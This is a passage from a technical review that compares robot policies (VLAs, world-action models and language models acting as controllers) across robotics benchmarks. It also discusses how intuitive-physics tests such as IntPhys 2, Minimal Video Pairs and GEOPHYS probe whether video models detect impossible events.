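Both results are now out of date. In June 2026, ACE ROBOTICS (2026) announced that its world model Kairos scored 89.0 on LIBERO-Plus, one point above the best VLA, ACoT-VLA. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Kairos 3.2* (2026), a successor trained on 200,000 hours of first-person video reached 96.5% in December. It also scored 90.6% on RoboTwin 2.0, where the tasks were familiar. Planning at run time, with a world model helping to select the robot's actions, raised that score by 0.7 points to 91.3%.

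The speed gap has closed too. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) describes a WAM with 7 billion parameters that can generate video and actions in a single denoising step. On the same data-centre processor, it needs 15 ms of computing for each second of robot motion, against 32 ms for π0.5. A call to either model takes about 32 ms, but the WAM's covers 2.13 seconds of motion and π0.5's covers one.

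The broadest current comparison is the leaderboard for RoboLab, a simulated benchmark of 120 tasks that NVIDIA runs. These are selected entries as of 5 December 2026.

| Entry | Kind | Parameters (billions) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMP1 | Language model as controller | not listed | 86.0 |
| SenseNova-RoboRSI | Language model as controller | not listed | 57.1 |
| BiMind v0.5 | VLA | 8 | 49.2 |
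| Praxis-1 | WAM | 27.3 | 46.2 |
| FLUX 3 Action | WAM | 7 | 42.9 |
| Cosmic | Motion planner with pretrained models | 0.35 | 42.3 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | WAM | 16 | 36.8 |
| BiMind v0.1 | VLA | 7 | 33.3 |
| π0.5 | VLA | 3.3 | 28.0 |
| DreamZero | WAM | 14 | 25.7 |
| GR00T N1.6 | VLA | 3 | 7.2 |
| π0 | VLA | 3.3 | 5.0 |

The best VLA and the best WAM are three percentage points apart. With 1,200 attempts each, chance would produce a gap that large about 15% of the time. The differences within each kind are far larger. π0 and π0.5 come from the same company and have the same number of parameters, but score 5.0% and 28.0%. Cosmic, a small system that combines pretrained networks with conventional task and motion planning, matches a WAM twenty times its size.

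The video company Runway published Praxis-1 in November with open weights. Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde Praxis-1 de Runway pour la robotique* (2026) describes it as a network that predicts video and actions together. Praxis-1 learned mainly from third-person video, not remote-controlled demonstrations, so its score gives some support to NVIDIA's claim that a WAM can learn from data that a VLA would struggle to use.

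Results on physical robots are similar. For *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues had evaluators at seven academic institutions run pairs of policies on the same kind of arm and compare the results without knowing which policy was which. NVIDIA reported that its Cosmos 3 model ranked first there at the time of writing. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* found that a VLA from the Chinese start-up Spirit was competing for first place but had few completed trials, because volunteers often did not finish the evaluations they had taken on.

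WAMs look stronger in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, where a simulated two-armed robot must complete household tasks that take a person about six minutes each. VLAs took the top two places in 2025, and the winner completed 12.4% of its attempts. The 2026 contest had twice as many tasks and tighter time limits. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that WAMs came second and third, with 41.2% and 39.6%. The best entry labelled as a VLA came sixth, with 28.9%. The winner scored 48.2% with a hierarchical system that its team describes as physical recursive self-improvement.

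### What else differs

The rise from 12.4% to 41.2% is unlikely to be due to video prediction alone. He and colleagues, who built the second-placed system, report that their WAM completed 21.3% of attempts on its own. Adding 17 sets of extra weights, each specialised for a handful of tasks, raised that to 26.9%. Choosing the best configuration for each task and adding specialists for picking, placing, opening and closing raised it to 38.1%. Nearly half of the final score therefore came from engineering around the model, and none of these comparisons tests the system without video prediction. He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate each component's contribution.

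Training data matters at least as much. *SWAM* (2026) tested WAMs with between zero and about 90,000 hours of video pretraining, and the one with none failed every attempt at every physical task, including stacking cups and folding a towel. For Kairos 3.2, increasing the training data from 50,000 to 200,000 hours raised success on a physical robot with few demonstrations from 46.4% to 75.0%. That difference of almost 29 points between two WAMs is larger than most published gaps between WAMs and VLAs.

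NVIDIA's own comparison supports the same conclusion, although the company interprets it differently. It trained two robot policies from Cosmos 3 with the same recipe, data and computing power. The one that started from the basic video model scored 28.1% on RoboLab, and the one that started from a version also trained on recorded actions from robots, cars and people scored 36.8%. NVIDIA calls this clear evidence that the improvement comes from the architecture. But by its own description, the two policies differed in their earlier training, so the gain seems to come from the extra action data. The WAM that started from the basic video model did no better than π0.5.

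Model size explains less than one might expect. *LoopedWAM* (2026) presents a WAM with 0.58 billion parameters that scores 90.6% on RoboTwin 2.0, matching Kairos 3.2. On the standard LIBERO tasks it scored 96.1%, while Fast-WAM, which is about ten times larger, scored 96.6% in the same comparison. Scores this close to 100% are weak evidence about either design, because the test tasks also appear in training and the models fail too rarely to distinguish them.

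Results can also depend on who runs the test. Most of the numbers above come from the makers of the winning system, who know how to tune it and may be less practised with its rivals. Zhang and colleagues had no stake in either kind of system, but they used LingBot-VA as its makers had released it and had to adapt π0.5 to the two-armed robot themselves. They also reran the older π0 on LIBERO-Plus and got 69.4%, while the benchmark's creators had reported 53.6%. That gap of almost 16 points, for one model on one benchmark, is more than four times the difference between π0.5 and Cosmos-Policy.

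DreamZero shows the same effect in the other kind of model. In its makers' tests on unfamiliar tasks, it scored more than twice as high as the best VLA, but on RoboLab it scores slightly below π0.5. Different tasks may account for some of this. NVIDIA's leaderboard shows no obvious favouritism, as the company's own VLA, GR00T N1.6, is close to the bottom.

Most published benchmarks also run too few attempts to tell two policies apart, according to NVIDIA. It calculates that measuring a success rate of about 90% with a margin of error of two percentage points takes around 1,000 attempts.

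The comparisons support only the fairly weak conclusion that video pretraining is a good way to get a capable policy when robot data is scarce, and that a VLA with enough varied robot data can match it. None of the benchmarks described here is designed to vary friction or weight, so they show little about whether either kind would work on a waxed floor.

### Missing labels, forces and rewards

If data explains so much, the choice between the two kinds of model may be a distraction. On one view, the main obstacle is turning recorded behaviour into something a robot can learn from. People have filmed a great deal of cooking, cleaning and repair, but the footage lacks three things a robot policy needs: the motor commands that would reproduce the movement on a particular robot, a description of the task, and a signal of whether things are going well.

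From a video of someone shoving the sliding box, a network could measure the box's starting speed and how far it slid, then calculate the friction. It could not calculate how hard the person pushed, because that depends on the box's mass, which drops out of the sliding formula. A robot that controls its motors by force needs to know how hard to push. The video also doesn't show whether the person wanted the box to stop where it did.

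People who argue this way want several tools, only one of which is a world model. The tools would label videos automatically, translate human movement into movements for a given robot, reconstruct scenes in three dimensions with plausible physics, and judge from video how far a task has progressed.

The evidence for this view is mixed. π0.7's quality labels support it, since they made clumsy episodes useful, and so does NVIDIA's gain from adding recorded actions. But Kairos 3.2 improved a great deal with more video alone, which suggests that a large enough generator can extract some of the missing information without labels. These results don't address forces, which cameras do not record. Tasks that depend on force, such as tightening a screw without stripping it, would be a good test of the limits of learning from video.

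### Language models as robot controllers

The two systems with the highest scores on RoboLab belong to neither kind. In both, a general-purpose language model controls the robot as an agent. It looks at the scene, calls tools or writes code, checks the result and tries again. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which combines many robot benchmarks into one index, ranked language models first and second in November, ahead of every dedicated robot policy. In August, the best policy reached 80% success on a quarter of the tasks in five benchmarks that the company has followed since January 2025, up only eight points from a year earlier. By November, the best policy did so on 43% of them.

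*OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that in September an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, with remarkably good results after five attempts. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (量子位/QbitAI, 2026) reports more systematic tests by the robotics company XDOF on physical two-armed robots. GPT-6 Astra completed 19.6% of attempts across 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2%. The newer model tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no earlier model had managed in 143 valid attempts. It also improved on tasks that require physical reasoning, such as pulling a towel to bring a distant toy within reach and tilting a tray so that a ball rolls into a bowl.

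Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) presents a benchmark that gives language models a little practice before scoring them. Each model controls a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid on ten household and industrial tasks. It gets five practice episodes per task and can keep only the notes and code it writes. The scored episodes take place in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details.

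A language model that can practise and take notes could handle the waxed floor in a way no VLA does. It could nudge the box, measure the slide, write the sliding formula as a line of code and solve it for the right speed. It would then be using an explicit world model at run time, as Craik described, but one it had built when it needed it. We can't tell from success rates whether the leading systems work like this when they meet unfamiliar physics.

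Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, and do much better when they supervise a pretrained controller or use simple orientation tools. A humanoid needs constant small corrections to stay upright, and a model that stops to reason between movements cannot make them in time. So a trained policy handles the quick reactions, and the language model decides what to attempt. Black Forest Labs reports that pairing its fast WAM with a reasoning model in this way gave up to 54% more successes per dollar.

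The other limit is time and computation. A system built on GPT-6 Astra attempted each BEHAVIOR task once and succeeded in 37% of attempts, close to the 41% of He and colleagues' WAM. It used an average of more than 70 million tokens and 400 minutes per task, including preparation. Meanwhile, dedicated policies have become less narrow. Physical Intelligence reports that π0.7, a single network, folds laundry, makes espresso and folds boxes with the same success rates as specialist models that the company had tuned to each job by trial and error, and is sometimes faster.

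## Whether video models register physically impossible events

Robot success rates indirectly measure what a network has learned about physics, because a robot can fail for other reasons, such as a weak grip or a misread instruction. Researchers can test a video model without a robot by giving it matched clips of possible and impossible events and checking whether it tells them apart, much as psychologists showed infants a screen that seemed to swing through a hidden box. Scores are nearly perfect on some of these tests and close to chance on others, sometimes for the same model.

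### Measuring surprise

An infant's surprise shows up as a longer look. A model's surprise is the gap between what it predicted and what came next. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, calculated it as

S = ‖p(f(past)) − g(future)‖₁

"Past" is a few frames of a clip and "future" is the frames that followed. As in the JEPA planners described earlier, f and g are encoders that produce latent states, and p is the predictor. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted latent state and the actual one. If the model predicted (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and the real frames gave (0.2, 0.4, 0.9), the surprise would be 0.1. If a ball vanished and the frames instead gave (0.8, 0.4, 0.1), the surprise would be 1.5.

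Garrido and colleagues moved this window along each clip and averaged the results. The average also rises when a clip is hard to predict for other reasons, so it is a poor guide to whether a single clip is impossible. In one set of clips of objects vanishing or appearing, the average surprise was 0.57 for impossible clips and 0.56 for possible ones, while the possible clips differed from one another by about 0.016. The team therefore compared clips in pairs that were identical apart from the impossible event, and counted a pair as correct if the impossible clip had the higher average. For single clips, they found the highest surprise at any moment worked better than the average.

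Researchers can score a clip by the likelihood a video generator assigns to it, which they estimate by adding noise to the clip and checking how well the generator removes it. A language model that accepts video produces only text, so researchers ask it which clip is impossible.

### Why the clips come in fours

A model could pass a test that pairs possible clips with impossible ones by learning, for example, that clips with deflected balls tend to be impossible. The IntPhys benchmarks, which Meta researchers helped to develop, guard against this by using four clips per scene. In an example from *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), a ball rolls down a path that may have a brick across it, and either changes course or carries straight on. The possible clips are those in which the ball changes course when the brick is there or carries straight on when it isn't. Each motion therefore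 appears in one possible clip and one impossible clip, and so does the brick.

Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, apply a strict scoring rule to these scenes. A scene counts as correct only if both possible clips get higher plausibility scores than both impossible ones:

min(possible scores) > max(impossible scores)

Suppose a model scores a scene's two possible clips 0.9 and 0.6 and its two impossible clips 0.7 and 0.2. It ranks both pairs correctly, with 0.9 above 0.7 and 0.6 above 0.2, but fails the scene because 0.7 is higher than 0.6. Random scores pass about 17% of scenes, because only one of the six possible choices for the two highest-scoring clips is correct. A model that relied only on whether the ball went straight would fail every scene, because it would always rank one possible and one impossible clip highest.

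Bordes and colleagues' own tables use a simpler measure, on which guessing scores 50%. A score of 50%, which is respectable under the strict rule, is therefore no better than chance in those tables.

### PLATO and built-in objects

The early successes relied on giving the model information it would otherwise have had to learn. In 2022 Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind published PLATO, a network that received each video frame with a mask marking which pixels belonged to which object. It compressed each object into a short code and learned to predict how the codes would change. After about 28 hours of simple animated video, its prediction error was larger for events that violated five physical concepts, including that objects persist and are solid, than for possible events. Similar networks that treated the image as a whole did much worse.

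This fitted Spelke's proposal that infants start with a few principles about objects. It also suggested that robot builders would have to specify objects by hand, which is difficult in a cluttered kitchen.

### V-JEPA and natural video

Garrido and colleagues tested whether a network could detect impossible events without being told what an object is. They used V-JEPA, the predecessor of Meta's V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting the latent states of hidden parts of a video. Its training videos included sports, hand movements and tutorials. They ran it on three existing tests without further training. IntPhys and GRASP use simulated scenes, and InfLevel-lab uses real objects filmed in a laboratory. The model picked the impossible clip in 98% of IntPhys pairs, 66% of GRASP pairs and 62% of InfLevel-lab pairs.

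Three other models scored only slightly better than networks with random weights. They were VideoMAEv2, which learns by predicting the pixels in hidden parts of a video, and two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini did not choose between the clips in 10–15% of cases, for instance because it answered that both were plausible, and these cases counted as errors.

The team also broke the results down by concept, using five smaller V-JEPA models and 20 untrained networks. The table gives the percentage of correct pairs, with the untrained networks' scores in brackets. "No gain" means no statistically significant advantage over the untrained networks, and a dash means the team reported no result.

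| Concept | IntPhys | GRASP | InfLevel-lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects persist | 85.7 (51.4) | 70.7 (54.1) | 72.1 (52.5) |
| Objects move along unbroken paths | 86.3 (51.2) | 65.0 (55.0) | – |
| Shape stays the same | 83.7 (51.7) | – | – |
| Unsupported objects fall off platforms | – | 98.1 (58.4) | – |
| Gravity | – | 74.9 (55.3) | no gain |
| Inertia | – | 62.0 (54.3) | – |
| Colour stays the same | – | no gain | – |
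| Solidity | – | no gain | no gain |
| Collision | – | no gain | – |

V-JEPA did best on events involving a single object and worst on those where objects interact. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions may be too rare in the training videos, or that a model may need to act on objects itself to learn about them. This weakness matters for robotics because pushing, grasping and stacking all depend on contact.

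V-JEPA's limited memory partly explains its results on InfLevel-lab's tests of gravity and solidity. In these tests, one sequence shows, for example, whether a cup has a bottom, and a later one shows something falling into the cup. V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at a time, so it never has both sequences available at once.

The failure on colour is probably a side effect of the design. Quentin Garrido told Quanta Magazine (2025) that discarding unnecessary information "is very important", and that V-JEPA aims to do it efficiently. A model cannot detect a change in something its encoder has discarded. *LeWorldModel*, the small planner described earlier, also reacted strongly to objects that jumped and weakly to objects that changed colour.

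### How much the result depends on the setup

Garrido and colleagues conclude that a network can acquire intuitive physics without built-in knowledge of objects. The evidence is strong for the persistence of objects. V-JEPA models trained on only 128 hours of unique video scored above 70% on every IntPhys concept, and a model with 115 million parameters scored above 85% overall. Hiding random patches instead of large blocks during training lowered scores by only about 5 points. Infants may still be born with such knowledge, since a machine's ability to learn it is weak evidence of how people acquire it.

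A lack of footage does not seem to be the main problem. *Learning Intuitive Physics Requires More Than Visual Data* describes a V-JEPA model trained on SAYCam, a collection of videos that captures part of what a child sees. The model performed comparably to the leading models with 0.01% as much data. Matching the leading models is less impressive if they are close to guessing, as they are on harder tests.

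The scores also depend on how many past frames each model was given. For every concept and model, Garrido and colleagues tested several numbers of frames and reported the best score. They describe this as measuring the best a model can achieve, and they treated the rival models the same way. When they used one fixed number of frames throughout, V-JEPA's scores fell but stayed above chance. The choice mattered most on GRASP, where untrained networks could also score well by exploiting accidental features of the clips.

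Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod raise a broader objection in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*. An object that teleports breaks a law of physics and also produces a sudden change that almost never occurs in ordinary video. A model could detect the change without having learned the law. The four-clip design balances what appears in the clips but not how unusual the transitions between frames are, so it does not remove this problem. The objection is strongest for concepts on which V-JEPA did well, such as persistence and unbroken paths.

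### IntPhys 2

In June 2025 Bordes and colleagues at Meta released IntPhys 2, partly because V-JEPA had come close to a perfect score on the original IntPhys. The new test has 1,416 clips in realistic settings such as a car park and a restaurant, and covers four concepts: objects persist, keep their shape and appearance, move along unbroken paths, and are solid. Objects stay out of view longer than in earlier tests, sometimes because the camera moves away and comes back. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and guessing would score 50%. The held-out clips are a separate set whose answers Meta keeps private.

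| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2 | IntPhys 2, held-out clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos (video generator) | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o | – | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

V-JEPA's accuracy fell from almost perfect to almost chance. V-JEPA 2 did best, but its score is the highest from about a dozen settings. On the 172 held-out pairs, where the team ran each model only once, V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4%, which guessing would reach about one time in 20. People had a harder task because they rated each clip by itself on a four-point scale, while the video models compared matched pairs.

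On the original IntPhys, online workers chose wrongly on 12.5% to 30% of pairs, depending on the concept, while the largest V-JEPA model did so on less than 0.3%. Bordes and colleagues attribute people's mistakes to the artificial walls that hid objects in that test. Since the model won by such a wide margin, yet people do better on slightly more realistic scenes, the original test probably did not measure the same ability in people and models.

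Cosmos's 85.4% on the original also weakens one of Garrido and colleagues' conclusions. They found that VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, scored near chance, while V-JEPA, which predicts in latent space, scored 98%, and they attributed the gap to the latent space. Cosmos predicts compressed images that it can turn back into pixels, and Bordes and colleagues class it as a pixel predictor. If that classification is right, the gap may have come mostly from other differences between V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2, such as their training data.

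Bordes and colleagues suspect that short-term memory limits performance. The clips last about ten seconds, and the video models process about 16 frames at a time. The language models mostly did worse when given more frames. The language models tested were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and older systems, so the results do not show how the much stronger models of late 2026 would do.

### Minimal Video Pairs

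Benno Krojer and colleagues published Minimal Video Pairs in the same month. It contains about 55,000 video questions, arranged so that two nearly identical clips share a question but have opposite answers. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both clips. A model that answers "yes" because that is usually right for a certain kind of question scores nothing, since "yes" is wrong for one clip in every pair. People scored 92.9%, the best open video-language model scored 40.2%, and guessing would score 25%.

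The pairing removes shortcuts that depend on the question or the general look of the scene, but it can't remove a cue that differs between the two clips, such as a sudden jump. Hu and colleagues have this kind of cue in mind.

### Reading physics out of frozen networks

V-JEPA's surprise score depends on two things, the information in its latent states and the predictor that uses it. Punzo and colleagues examined only the information. They froze six video models, trained probes on their internal states to label clips as possible or impossible, and compared three kinds of probe:

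- A linear probe averages the states over the whole clip and weighs up the result.
- A small neural network works from the same average but can combine its numbers in more complicated ways.
- An attentive probe works from the full sequence of states, so it can compare different moments.

The IntPhys 2 evaluation used 151 scenes for training and 51 others for testing, scored by the strict rule, under which chance is 17%. The Minimal Video Pairs evaluation kept 4,943 pairs about physical plausibility and used 989 of them for testing. LTX-Video is a diffusion generator, and V-JEPA 2.1 came out in 2026. The table gives the average percentage correct at each model's best layer.

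| | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, small network | IntPhys 2, attentive | Pairs, linear | Pairs, small network | Pairs, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4 | 45.8 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 87.7 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 54.2 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 86.3 | 94.4 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 36.6 | 39.9 | 58.8 | 43.2 | 71.9 | 92.5 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 35.3 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 64.7 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 51.0 | 47.7 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 66.4 | 89.9 |
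| LTX-Video | 49.7 | 45.1 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 68.6 | 83.0 |

The models' ranking depends on the probe. On IntPhys 2, VideoMAE ranks last with the linear probe and first with the attentive one. On the pairs, LTX-Video ranks first with the linear probe and last with the attentive one, and it also ranks last on IntPhys 2 with the attentive probe. V-JEPA 2.1, the newest model tested, does no better than the original V-JEPA, and larger networks do not consistently outperform smaller ones.

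The test has 51 scenes, so each scene is worth about two points. VideoMAE's lead over V-JEPA 2 is four scenes, or about eight points, while V-JEPA 2's score varied by about 12 points between repeated runs. Punzo and colleagues found that most differences between V-JEPA and VideoMAE models of matching size were not statistically significant.

These scores are much higher than those based on surprise. An attentive probe on a V-JEPA model gets both clips of a pair right 95% of the time on the Minimal Video Pairs subset, which consists almost entirely of clips from InfLevel-lab and GRASP. V-JEPA's surprise picked out the impossible clip only 62% of the time on InfLevel-lab and 66% on GRASP. One explanation is that the encoder represents the relevant events but the predictor fails to turn them into surprise. If so, a low surprise score is poor evidence that a model lacks the information.

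The other explanation is that the probe itself learned what the impossible version of each experimental set-up looks like. It trained on almost 3,000 labelled pairs from the same few set-ups as the test pairs. When Punzo and colleagues shuffled the labels and retrained the probe, its scores dropped to between 9% and 17% on the pairs and between 8% and 20% on IntPhys 2. This rules out the possibility that the probe scores well without any real pattern to learn, but it could still have learned a pattern specific to those set-ups. Training the probe on some kinds of experiment and testing it on others would distinguish between the two explanations.

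Punzo and colleagues also scrambled the order of the frames. This lowered the attentive probes' scores on the pairs by 14 to 49 points, so the order of events clearly mattered there. On IntPhys 2 the effect varied. V-JEPA 2.1's score did not change, and VideoMAE still passed about half the scenes, three times as many as expected by chance. Some violations are visible in any order. For example, a probe can detect that a ball is red in some frames and blue in others without any representation of motion.

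Even a perfect probe score would not mean that a network uses the information, as the erasure experiment on Fast-WAM showed. Nobody has yet removed these plausibility signals from a robot's network to check whether it starts to misjudge contact.

### GEOPHYS and still images

Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPHYS*, reached high scores with networks that had never trained on video. They passed each frame of a clip separately through an encoder trained on still images, which turns the frame into a list of numbers, so a clip becomes a path through the space of such lists. They measured how uneven the path's steps are, how sharply it turns, how much the turning varies, how fast it accelerates and how badly a straight-line forecast misses the next point. They judged the clip with the rougher path to be the impossible one.

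Suppose one of the numbers tracks the position of a ball. In an ordinary clip it might be 0, 10, 20, 30, 40. The steps are equal, so the acceleration is always zero. If the ball teleports, the sequence might be 0, 10, 20, 60, 70, with accelerations of 0, 30 and −30.

LikePhys contains 650 pairs of simulated clips, one physically possible and one impossible, covering balls, cloth, fluids and shadows. Single encoders were correct on 78–81% of pairs, and four encoders combined reached 98.3%. Twelve video generators, scored by likelihood, got between 39% and 56%. Eight of them assigned a higher likelihood to the impossible version of a waving flag in more than three-quarters of pairs. Random guessing would have split evenly, so their likelihoods probably reflect something other than physics, such as how smooth or still a clip is.

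On IntPhys 2, each of the four encoders alone scored 59–62%, using whichever of its layers did best on that benchmark. These scores are slightly above V-JEPA 2's, so a model can score around 60% without video training or any knowledge of physics. Combining the four by majority vote gave 77.5%, and taking the answer of whichever encoder was most confident about each pair gave 93.3%, close to the human score of 96.4%.

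The last figure is surprisingly high. The four encoders average about 2.4 correct answers per pair, so if the most confident one is right 93.3% of the time, the other three must be right only about half the time, no better than guessing. Confidence would have to be an almost perfect guide to which encoder's answer to use, and this part of the result most needs an independent check. The combined score separated possible from impossible clips less well when the team used one threshold for all the clips instead of comparing within pairs. A randomly chosen impossible clip was rated less plausible than a randomly chosen possible one about 82% of the time.

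Internò and colleagues say they do not claim the encoders represent physics, and their comparison with brain recordings supports this caution. In their clips, one object goes behind a screen and two come out, or two go in and one comes out. In both people and one of the encoders, the measured signal rose in the first case and fell in the second, so the signal seems to follow the number of objects in view. While the objects were hidden, the encoder's signal dropped to almost nothing, but the signal in people's brains stayed high, which fits the idea that people keep track of things they can't see.

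GEOPHYS also gives a clip the same score whether it runs forwards or backwards. A clip of the box from earlier sections sliding to rest therefore scores the same as its reverse, where the box starts moving by itself and speeds up, which is impossible on a flat floor. The method may still be a useful filter for generated videos, where objects often jump or dissolve.

### Possible outcomes and correct predictions

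A model can judge whether an event is plausible without predicting it exactly. A shove at 1.33 m/s sends the box 0.3 m on the ordinary floor and 0.9 m on the waxed one. Both distances, and any in between, are possible, so a model that had learned only that boxes slide for a while and then stop would rate all of these clips as plausible. But a robot relying on that model could not choose how fast to shove the box to move it a given distance.

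The four-clip design could be adapted to test for this knowledge. Each clip would show a nudge at 0.5 m/s followed by a shove at 1.33 m/s on the same floor. The nudge moves the box 4 cm on the ordinary floor and 13 cm on the waxed one. The two possible clips would show 4 cm followed by 30 cm, and 13 cm followed by 90 cm. The impossible clips would swap the endings. Each movement would be ordinary and smooth on its own, so only a model that used the nudge to estimate the floor's friction could detect the impossible clips. InfLevel-lab's cup tests are similar in that the opening sequence determines what can happen later, and V-JEPA did no better on them than an untrained network.

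Even then, V-JEPA would not be a world model in the sense used here, because, as Garrido and colleagues note, it predicts the future as an observer and cannot take an action into account. V-JEPA 2-AC, the version that plans for robot arms, does take actions into account, but the surprise tests above used versions that do not. A natural test for V-JEPA 2-AC would keep the scene fixed, change the action, and measure whether the model's surprise rises when a harder shove sends the box less far.

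## Prediction in unfamiliar physical situations, and what would count as understanding

A robot deciding how hard to push a box needs a correct prediction, not just a plausible one, and the floor may be unlike any in its training. Critics often say that current systems can't supply such predictions because they interpolate, meaning that they blend or copy cases they have seen. According to the survey *World Models*, video generators have learned regularities, such as that liquids flow and objects generally fall, but nothing in them enforces physical laws.

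Suppose the robot pushing the sliding box has trained on floors with friction coefficients between 0.1 and 0.3 and then meets one at 0.05. If it copies the speed that worked on the most similar floor it has practised on, it shoves at 0.77 m/s and the box slides 0.6 m, twice as far as it should. A robot using the square-root rule would shove at the correct speed, 0.54 m/s. The two robots would have done equally well on every floor in the training range.

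### Balls at unfamiliar speeds

In a simulator, researchers know the laws exactly and can choose what to leave out of training. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, used a two-dimensional simulator to make clips of coloured balls that rolled at constant speed, collided without losing energy, or fell after a horizontal launch. They trained video generators from scratch on these clips. Each generator received the first three frames, which are enough to work out a ball's speed, and produced the rest. Software then measured the balls' speed in the generated frames.

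A model with 310 million parameters, trained on 3 million clips, had an average speed error of 0.012 for rolling balls whose size and speed were within the training range. This was almost perfect, since the software that measured speed had an error of 0.010 on the true clips. Outside the training range, the model's error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. More training data and larger models did little to reduce it. A mid-sized model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 outside the range when trained on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million clips, and a larger model with 456 million parameters did no better.

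The failures followed a pattern. Kang and colleagues trained one model on balls that moved at speeds from 2.5 to 4, then gave it the opening frames of clips with slower balls. In the frames the model generated, the balls tended to speed up immediately into the training range. When the training set also contained mirrored clips, so that balls rolled both ways, some slow balls turned round and rolled back. The models had not learned a general rule that a rolling ball keeps its speed, though this is one of the simplest laws in physics.

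In another test, every ball in training was red and every square was blue. Given the first frames of a blue ball, the model turned it into a square, and it turned red squares into balls, in all 1,400 test cases. The researchers paired other properties in the same way and found that the models matched new clips to training clips by colour first, then size, then speed, then shape.

The results were much better for new combinations of familiar things. In these clips, a red ball and four other objects fell and hit one another. The four were chosen from eight types, such as jars and bars, which gives 70 possible combinations. People judged what share of the generated clips broke physical laws.

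| Combinations in training | Model size (millions of parameters) | Implausible clips, familiar combinations | Implausible clips, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 456 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 456 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 456 | 2% | 10% |
| 60 | 90 | 3% | 24% |

The number of clips rose tenfold along with the number of combinations, so the table can't fully separate the effect of variety from the effect of more data. But every model did well on familiar combinations, which suggests that the extra variety is what mattered.

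The models also handled gaps inside the training range better than values beyond it. A model trained only on very slow and very fast balls pushed medium speeds towards one extreme or the other, but narrowing the gap removed most of the errors. With collisions, the models handled pairs of speeds between those in the training data and failed on pairs outside them.

These models therefore do only interpolate, but interpolation covers more than the word "only" suggests. The experiment is also weak evidence about the limits of today's commercial generators, which have trained on footage of balls at every ordinary speed, whereas Kang and colleagues trained their networks only on a few coloured shapes.

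### Orbits without a law of gravity

A model can also predict something well without using the law that governs it. In the 17th century, the astronomer Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately with geometric rules that did not involve forces. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the orbits and also applied to other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a neural network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned something like Newton's law.

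The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next positions of the planets. On new systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then trained the transformer a little further, on a small share of the true forces, to output the gravitational force on each planet. This should have been easy if the network had represented orbits in Newton's terms, because force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them.

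The predicted forces were poor, even for our own solar system. Vafa and colleagues then used a program to search for the formula that best fit the network's force predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. The program found five different formulas, all nonsensical, and three did not contain the distance. When they gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

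The comparison is partly unfair to the network. The simulated planets were much lighter than their suns, and a light planet's mass barely affects its orbit, just as the sliding box's mass doesn't affect how far it slides. But the force on a planet is proportional to its mass, so the network had to infer the mass from orbits that hardly reveal it, while the model it was compared with received the mass directly. This can't explain the whole failure, because a network that had learned the law but not the planet's mass would still have predicted forces that weaken with the square of the distance.

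Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason for such failures by studying the board game Othello. They trained networks to predict legal moves, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often contained mistakes, but they frequently allowed the same legal moves as the true boards, so the networks had kept enough information about the board to do their original task. Networks whose learning followed the true board more closely did better at learning new tasks about it.

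### Generated video against filmed experiments

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduces Physics-IQ, a test that uses films of real experiments instead of simulated balls and planets, which are far from anything a robot meets. Its 66 experiments cover solids, fluids, heat, light and magnetism. In one, a row of dominoes falls with a rubber duck standing in the middle. The team filmed each experiment twice from three angles. A video model gets a text description and either the first three seconds or, if it accepts only a picture, the last frame of those three seconds, and must generate the next five seconds.

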